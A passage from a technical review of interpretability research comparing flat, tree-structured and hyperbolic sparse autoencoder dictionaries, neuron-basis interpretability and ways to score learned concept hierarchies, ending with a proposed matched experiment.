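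The cones also make corrections easier. If a user switches off "animal", the method switches off every concept in the animal cone, including "dog". Uyterlinde and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from WordNet to work out how strict the test for cone membership should be for parents at different distances from the centre. A linear dictionary can do something similar if it records which latent is the parent. In Tree SAE, for example, switching off the bird latent closes the owl latent's gate.

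HyCoCLIP is one of the families in which Kim and colleagues found open cones, but its cones are useful here, perhaps because of the choice of K. Uyterlinde and colleagues set K to 0.04 and c to 0.1, and removed concepts with ρ below 0.27, about a fifth of the total. With these settings, cones are fully open when ρ is below about 0.25, so the filter removes every concept whose cone would be useless. With K = 0.1, every concept with ρ below 0.63 would have a fully open cone.

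The most general remaining concepts have a u of only about 0.09, where hyperbolic space is almost flat. The improvement on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from using both direction and distance from the centre, while cosine similarity uses only direction. Comparing against a flat cone on the same embeddings would be a better test of whether curvature matters.

Even if it does, this evidence applies only partly to SAEs. HyCoCLIP was trained to place concepts in cones, and ordinary language models aren't. The bottleneck also doesn't reconstruct activations, so it never has to add a bird part and an owl part.

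### Art styles in flat and curved space

*Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (Flo and Grossmann, 2026) tests a setup closer to that of an SAE, with a curved layer on top of an ordinary flat model. The experiment used 81,446 paintings in 27 styles and a frozen image model, CLIP. A small network mapped CLIP's output to either flat space or a Poincaré ball. In that space, each style had a learned point called a prototype. The closer a painting was to a style's prototype, the higher its predicted probability of belonging to that style.

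Training also encouraged the distances between prototypes to match a tree of art history, in which Baroque, for example, branches off from the Renaissance. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between two prototypes and Tᵢⱼ is the number of steps between their styles in the tree, the penalty was

λ · average of (Dᵢⱼ/D̄ − Tᵢⱼ/T̄)²

where D̄ and T̄ are the average distances and λ sets the strength. The researchers ran 150 experiments with different curvatures, numbers of dimensions and values of λ. The table compares the most accurate flat and hyperbolic versions. Sibling recall measures how well a painting's five nearest neighbours recover closely related styles.

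| | Flat | Hyperbolic | CLIP without a learned layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct style | 65.9% | 60.6% | 64.1% |
| Sibling recall | 0.136 | 0.188 | 0.160 |
| Average distortion of the tree | 1.74 | 1.86 | – |

The hyperbolic version had better local neighbourhoods but was less accurate. Flo and Grossmann don't say which version reproduced the whole tree better, because the result changed with the measure and with the tree they compared against. The local advantage was more stable and also appeared with trees built automatically from image features.

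The size of that advantage is less certain. Flo and Grossmann report an average of 8.7 percentage points across matched runs, but their results for individual numbers of dimensions imply at most about 5. Flat sibling recall also fell from 0.221 with two dimensions to 0.142 with 64, while hyperbolic sibling recall stayed near 0.19 throughout. This is the reverse of the pattern expected from the distortion argument, in which flat space has the most trouble fitting a tree when it has few dimensions.

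These prototypes were in strongly curved space, unlike the models that Kim and colleagues examined. In the two-dimensional version, they settled at almost the same radius near the edge of the ball, where u is about 35. A ring like this separates the styles but does not show which came first in the tree.

Following the tree too strictly reduced accuracy in both geometries. With λ = 3, the prototypes matched the tree much better, but accuracy fell to 46.9% in flat space and 37.4% in hyperbolic space. A curved SAE might involve a similar tradeoff between a neater hierarchy and more accurate reconstructions, although results from paintings and class labels are only weak evidence about language models.

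### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Dictionaries of either kind became popular because a model's own neurons seemed too hard to read. Several researchers challenged that view in late 2026. The neurons in question are the hidden units of a model's MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers that move information between tokens. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its own activation value and adds the result to the model's activation. An MLP layer's output is therefore

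a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is the value of neuron i and wᵢ is its fixed vector. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but it is exact, because the model itself performs this sum.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons have one main job. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and the paper counts each sign, or pole, separately. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were still unexplained.

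Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire then tested this on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values they studied to zero, which increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

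Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme reached similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. In their second article, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

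The number of neurons a model needs varies a lot. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in Qwen. Although the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, it needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if each neuron is readable, it is hard to follow thousands at a time.

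Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse as SAE latents for tracing how a model reaches an answer, so sparsity is no longer a reason to prefer an SAE for this task. A curved dictionary is even harder to justify, because it would replace sums that the model computes with an operation that the model doesn't use.

Learned dictionaries such as SAEs may still be necessary for the activations between layers, which are the ones they usually decompose. These activations combine the outputs of many neurons and attention layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in them, but not in the neurons.

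Readable neurons don't provide a concept tree either. In the image models that Cammarata trained, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific cars. This resembles splitting in SAEs. Cammarata also describes single neurons that branch into new uses. One responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". But "do it yourself" isn't a kind of "iy", so a tree of how neurons develop would be quite different from WordNet. Researchers who want to know which neurons represent birds and which represent owls would still have to work out the hierarchy themselves.

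## How to judge a concept tree

Researchers can get a concept tree from a flat SAE, a tree-structured one or a hyperbolic map, but they haven't agreed on how to test whether the tree is good. Most designers use a score that is close to their own training objective. Luo and colleagues train each parent latent to match the sum of its children, then count how often the parent's firing disagrees with the children's. Nickel and Kiela trained embeddings of WordNet's nouns to lie near those of their more general concepts, then ranked the nouns by distance. Muchane and colleagues relied mostly on reconstruction and interpretability, which can both be good even if a latent has the wrong parent. Published scores can't settle the dispute about geometry, because nobody has tested flat, tree-structured and curved dictionaries in the same way.

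### Six requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues proposed a common test that needs a graph of parents and children but no human labels. It starts from a measure of how specific each latent is. For a latent f, this is the average similarity between the images on which it fires:

s_m(f) = Σ ã(x)ã(y)·sim(x, y) / Σ ã(x)ã(y)

Both sums run over pairs of images x and y. Here ã is how strongly the latent fires, rescaled from 0 to 1, and sim is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings. A latent for owls should score higher than one for animals, because pictures of owls resemble one another more than pictures of animals in general do.

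Besides asking that each latent be interpretable, Grandien and colleagues set six requirements:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | Share of links in which s_m is lower for the parent than for the child |
| Sibling similarity | Average cosine similarity between siblings, using the 20 images on which each fires most strongly |
| Activation implication | P(parent fires, given that the child fires) |
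| Activation dominance | P(parent's value ≥ child's value, given that both fire) |
| Refinement frequency | P(at least one child fires, given that the parent fires) |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's value and its strongest child's value, on images where any child fires |

Suppose a bird latent has two children, owl and robin, and the three latents have these values on six images:

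| Image | Bird | Owl | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The owl latent fires on four images and the bird latent fires on three of those, so activation implication is 0.75. Both fire on images 1 to 3, and the bird latent is at least as strong on the first two, so dominance is about 0.67. The bird latent fires on five images and has an active child on four of them, so refinement frequency is 0.8. On images 1 to 5, the bird latent is always weaker when its strongest child is stronger, so the conditional correlation is −1, the worst possible value.

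Image 4 is a case of ordinary absorption, since the bird latent does not fire on an owl. On images 1 to 3 the bird latent still fires, but it fades as the owl latent strengthens. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. A test that only checks whether the parent fires would miss it. Without image 4, activation implication would be a perfect 1, while the conditional correlation would still be −1. Soft absorption would also cause a detector that reports a bird only when the bird latent's value exceeds 3 to miss the clearest owls.

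The dominance and correlation scores assume that a latent's value measures how strong the evidence for its concept is. Like the order constraint on latents, this assumption may be too strict, because in Peng and colleagues' theory a true child feature can be stronger than its parent. A model may be surer that it sees an egg than that the egg is a chicken's, but Grandien and colleagues allow for exceptions by requiring only that the parent be stronger on average.

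The abstractness score also doesn't check whether the child belongs under the parent, only whether it is more specific. An owl latent placed under "kitchen" could pass. But a real taxonomy does score well. When Grandien and colleagues treated the class labels of ImageNet, a large image dataset with a known hierarchy, as latents, abstractness was 0.94, compared with the 0.5 that random links would score.

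### Six SAE designs on image data

Grandien and colleagues then compared six kinds of SAE on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that reads text and images. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active at a time. Four of them were a flat TopK SAE, matching pursuit, the design by Muchane and colleagues, and the design by Bussmann and colleagues. The fifth, EWG-SAE, divides its latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. The sixth is a Matryoshka variant that nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionaries, so it has to reconstruct each activation from its 64 strongest latents, then from 128, and so on.

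Muchane and colleagues' design comes with its own links. For the others, the researchers linked latents that fired together, using the 90% threshold described earlier. On CLIP, the graphs looked like this:

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
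| Muchane and colleagues' design | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had essentially two levels. The nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE went deeper. Its bird latent had a child for chickens, which had children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird latent also had a child for angels, probably because of their wings. Another latent had both swimming pools and billiard tables as children, presumably because CLIP learned from captions and both are called "pool".

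Some of this extra depth may be repetition. For about 1,700 of the SAE's latents, more than half the images that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both. Most of these latents were in the lower levels. The second level was clearly more specific than the first, but the levels below it were hardly more specific than the second.

Low absorption doesn't guarantee a good hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE removed most of the absorption in the first-letter test, but here it learned mostly broad latents, and its abstractness score was about what random links would give.

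Muchane and colleagues' design had the opposite problem. Its children fire only with their parents, and every active parent selects a child, so the architecture guarantees consistent firing. But its abstractness score was close to zero, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, while the images that activated its children had no obvious theme. The test used a small version with 361 parents, 32 of which fired on each image, so the average parent was active on about 9% of images. In the language-model version, with about 16,000 parents, the figure was 0.2%. The low score may therefore be due to the dictionary's small size as much as its design.

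Soft absorption occurred in every SAE with a CLIP graph. The average conditional correlation was positive, but each SAE had many parents that weakened as their children strengthened. The flat SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity and poorly on dominance, correlation and refinement frequency.

The designs ranked similarly on all three image encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to SAE training rather than to the activations. They suggest that a less sparse SAE that fires consistently might be more useful than a sparser one that doesn't. Defenders of the flat dictionary would agree about the sparsity, though the experiment didn't vary it.

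These results come entirely from images. Even the Gemma activations came from image patches, with no text in the prompt. The comparison also did not include Tree SAE, Luo and colleagues' forest, or any curved dictionary.

Building graphs from co-firing puts matching pursuit at a disadvantage, because its encoder subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next, which makes similar latents less likely to fire together. When the researchers instead linked latents by how closely their values matched on images where the child fired, they did get a graph, with 504 latents. But parents fired with their children only 12% of the time, and abstractness was 0.03. This method also depends on firing patterns, so it isn't an independent check. Still, both latents would have fired if the encoder had chosen bird and then owl, as its designers intended.

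### Parents that only fire at the right time

Two latents that fire together are not necessarily parent and child. Cao and colleagues found a latent in one Tree SAE that fired on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Its vector closely matched the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Most rarer latents fired only when it did, so a test based on co-firing alone would count it as their parent.

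Removing very common latents would solve that case, but not that of the "time" latent paired with political words, because that latent was not especially common. To reject such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition:

S(p, c) = min(d\*·d_c, d\*·d_p)

Here d_p and d_c are the decoder vectors of the supposed parent and child, and d\* is the true direction of the child's concept. All three have length 1. The researchers estimate d\* by training a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires. The score is high only if both latents help rebuild the child's concept.

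If an owl token's activation is p + c, where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1, then d\* is (p + c)/√2. The bird and owl vectors each have a dot product of 0.71 with d\*, so the pair scores 0.71. A "time" vector perpendicular to both would score 0. But the absorbed owl vector (p + c)/√2 would also score 0.71 when paired with bird, even though the bird latent doesn't fire on owls, so the reconstruction condition can't replace the co-firing condition.

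Cao and colleagues give an example of why both conditions are necessary. The "time" latent has a child that fires on "Monday". Apart from the child's own vector, the vector closest to the child's probe belonged to a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", and the next closest belonged to the "time" latent. Reconstruction alone would therefore have placed the "Monday" latent under the prefix latent instead of the "time" latent.

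The condition also depends on how the probe is trained. A probe that has to distinguish owls from other birds, as well as from everything else, can do so using c alone. The true parent would then score 0, because p is perpendicular to c. This didn't happen in the cases Cao and colleagues examined, since their genuine pairs scored well. Still, a fair comparison should use the same probe and the same negative examples for every dictionary.

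For a broader test, they sampled 100 possible parents from each SAE and counted the pairs in which both vectors were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAE found many more such pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit, and its built-in links were slightly more accurate than links based on co-firing in the same SAE. However, Tree SAE was also being scored on a condition that Cao and colleagues had designed its loss to satisfy.

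### What distance scores measure

Researchers who change the geometry usually compare distances in the embedding with path lengths in a tree. van Spengler and Mettes define the average error as

average of |distance in space − distance in tree| / distance in tree

and report it alongside the worst-case distortion defined earlier. MAP, the ranking score from the WordNet experiment, uses only the order of the distances.

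The scores can disagree about the same vectors. Take the chain owl, bird, animal, mammal, dog, and place it using the sum-of-edges encoding:

| How we measure distance | Average error | Worst-case distortion | MAP for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 22% | 2 | 1 |
| Squared distance | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the squared distance | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The vectors are identical in all three rows. *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding* (2020) fits the best overall scale before calculating the average error, so that a change of scale alone, as in the last row, does not add to the error.

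Papers define MAP differently. van Spengler and Mettes check whether each concept is closest to its neighbours in the tree, while *Modality Matching Matters* (2025), a paper on measuring distances between languages, checks whether it is close to all its ancestors. Suppose the concepts nearest to owl are, in order, bird, robin and animal. Owl scores 1 if we count only its neighbour, bird, but 0.83 (the average of 1/1 and 2/3) if we count both its ancestors, bird and animal. *Modality Matching Matters* chose a hyperbolic model because it ranked ancestors best, and its advantage was largest when there were few dimensions.

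Grandien and colleagues adapted cophenetic correlation, a measure from clustering research, to test whether pairs of latents are more similar when their closest shared ancestor is deeper in the tree. In a two-level tree, this only tests whether siblings are more alike than latents with different parents. On CLIP, the scores ranged from 0.02 for EWG-SAE to 0.25 for the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE, with 0.19 for the flat SAE. Near-duplicate siblings raise the score, which may have helped the Matryoshka SAE.

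The distance between two concepts is the same in both directions, so researchers need a separate test of which one is the parent. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) suggests a check for classifiers. A classifier that has learned to label "animal, dog" as a general word followed by a specific one should give the opposite label to "dog, animal". It will fail if it recognises only that the words are related.

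In hyperbolic models, distance from the centre is supposed to supply this direction. Kim and colleagues predicted the distance between classes in a taxonomy from the angle between their embeddings. Adding the difference in the classes' distances from the centre didn't detectably improve the prediction. Since flat models have angles too, a good correlation with a taxonomy isn't evidence that a hyperbolic model uses distance from the centre.

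### How training on a tree guarantees a good score

A method that trains on WordNet distances can score well on those distances without showing anything about a language model. Park and colleagues, for example, studied 593 noun concepts in a space of 2,048 dimensions. If the concepts' vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any 593 points, including the positions in a sum-of-edges encoding, where squared distances match WordNet perfectly. Because the map is so flexible, another linear map would match a tree with the same shape and randomly shuffled names just as well.

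Limiting the map to a few dimensions makes this harder, but training on the right answers still helps. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) trained a pair of encoders to find a concept's more general terms in WordNet. At first the encoders did worse on distant ancestors, which were rare in the training pairs, but a second stage of training gave good results at every distance tested, up to eight levels. The score depended heavily on how the encoders were trained, as well as on the space.

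Holding out individual links doesn't fully solve the problem. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a probe on BERT had to recognise whether one word was a more general term for another. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the general word was absent from training, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were. A stricter test would leave out a whole branch, such as every bird, and train on mammals, plants and tools.

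Even an honest match with a human taxonomy may not describe the model. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, built trees by clustering the class embeddings of 13 image-and-text models. They measured two things:

- Plausibility is how well the tree's links match a human ontology. A link gets full marks if the ontology has a path of one or two steps from parent to child, partial marks for a longer path, and none if there is no path.
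- Faithfulness is the share of the model's usual accuracy that remains when it classifies by walking down the tree, choosing the nearest branch each time.

Faithfulness averaged 94% with 10 classes but only 26% across the ImageNet tests, which had up to 1,000. The two measures were negatively correlated, at about −0.6 for two of the three ontologies and −0.2 for the third. Trees from text embeddings looked more human, and trees from image embeddings were more faithful. One image-based tree put bird next to deer, which does not match zoological classification but could accurately describe which classes are similar in that model's representations. An evaluation of a dictionary meant to explain a model should not penalize such a grouping if the model uses it.

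### A matched experiment

*How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026) comes closest so far to a fair test of curvature. Byrman, Das and colleagues trained four kinds of hyperbolic image-and-text model in two sizes, and a flat twin for each with the same losses, data and training schedule. The flat twins differed only in leaving out the function that moves the network's output into hyperbolic space and in measuring distances and cones in flat space.

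The flat and hyperbolic twins performed about equally. On scores based on WordNet, the flat version did better in 30 comparisons, the hyperbolic version did better in 9, and they tied in one. Removing the function from the finished hyperbolic models changed their average classification and retrieval scores by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Their curvature had fallen to its minimum allowed value in the first tenth of training, so they were nearly flat for most of training. The experiment shows that existing hierarchical losses work without curvature, but it doesn't test a strongly curved model. Each version also had only one training run.

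A similar experiment on dictionaries could use activations from one middle layer of a language model, such as the Gemma-2-2B layer on which Bussmann and colleagues trained. It would need these dictionaries:

| Dictionary | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Flat, at several widths and levels of sparsity | Whether more latents and a looser limit are enough |
| Tree-structured, with a linear decoder | Whether built-in levels or parents help |
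| Curved, with parents and children | Whether curvature helps as well |
| Flat twin of the curved dictionary | Whether any benefit comes from its other rules |

Each comparison should use the same training tokens, number of parameters and average L0, counting both parent and child latents. Testing the effect of curvature would require holding it fixed, or at least checking that training hasn't flattened the space. The curved decoder should also combine latents by something like Möbius addition, not just in the tangent space at the centre.

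The researchers could then score each dictionary's tree twice, once with its own links, if it has any, and once with links from a shared procedure that requires both co-firing and reconstruction. It would also help to separate the choice of distance from the quality of the embedding. *Intrinsic Associative Memory on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) does this for WordNet by running a curved and a flat retrieval method on the same hyperbolic coordinates. It tests both methods on 128 specific concepts left out of training, but the training data still includes those concepts' parents and siblings, so leaving out whole branches would be a harder test.

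Every score needs a baseline. One option is to shuffle the concept names within each level of the tree, which keeps its shape and depth but breaks the true links between parents and children. If children are farther from the centre than their parents in 80% of true pairs and 78% of shuffled ones, only the difference of 2 percentage points could be evidence of a hierarchy. For less familiar measures, random trees can provide the baseline. Schwalbe and colleagues use an edit distance that runs from 0 for identical trees to 1. Two random trees with 1,000 leaves score about 0.54, so a score of 0.5 for trees of that size would be only slightly better than random.

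Repeated runs matter too. Kim and colleagues found that even an ordinary flat CLIP model passed their screening threshold for hierarchical vector lengths at one of three sizes. They also planted a known hierarchy in artificial data to check that their tests could find one. Without the same check on the dictionaries, a negative result could just mean that the tests missed a hierarchy that was there.

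The last part of the experiment would test whether the model uses the hierarchy. The experimenter would remove the owl latent's contribution from the activation on a sentence about an owl, then let the model continue. Ideally, the model would respond as it does when the sentence says "bird". It would still predict that the animal has feathers, but give a lower probability to it hunting at night. If the dictionary has separate vectors p for bird and c for owl, removing c from p + c leaves p. If the owl latent has absorbed the bird latent, removing it takes away both p and c, and the model may also stop predicting that the animal has feathers.

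This test is fair to a curved dictionary because it compares the model's answers, not the distances between latents. The curved dictionary would rebuild the activation without the owl, and the researchers would add the resulting change to the original activation. They should compare each edit with a random one of the same size and keep the number of edited dimensions small. In experiments on trees within a reasoning task, Dawes and colleagues found that keeping more dimensions, up to 50, made their probe more accurate but removal less targeted.

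The possible results would favour different positions:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| A wide flat SAE with a looser sparsity limit does as well as the others on new branches and in the removal test | Keeping the flat list |
| Tree-structured SAEs do better at the same size and L0, and flat ones don't catch up as they grow | Building a tree into a linear dictionary |
| The curved dictionary beats the linear ones and also its own flat twin, in a region where curvature is strong | Changing the geometry |
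| The curved dictionary and its flat twin both beat the other linear ones by the same amount | Adopting the twin's rules in a linear dictionary |
| The curved dictionary wins on tree distances but not in the removal test | Using hyperbolic space only for maps |
| No dictionary does better on the real tree than on shuffled ones, although the tests find planted trees | None of the three, at least for that tree and layer |

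The answer might differ between hierarchies, so researchers should report results for animals, places, spelling and other domains separately. A single average could hide that a tree-structured dictionary helps with animals but not places, or that a curved one helps only with the deepest branches.
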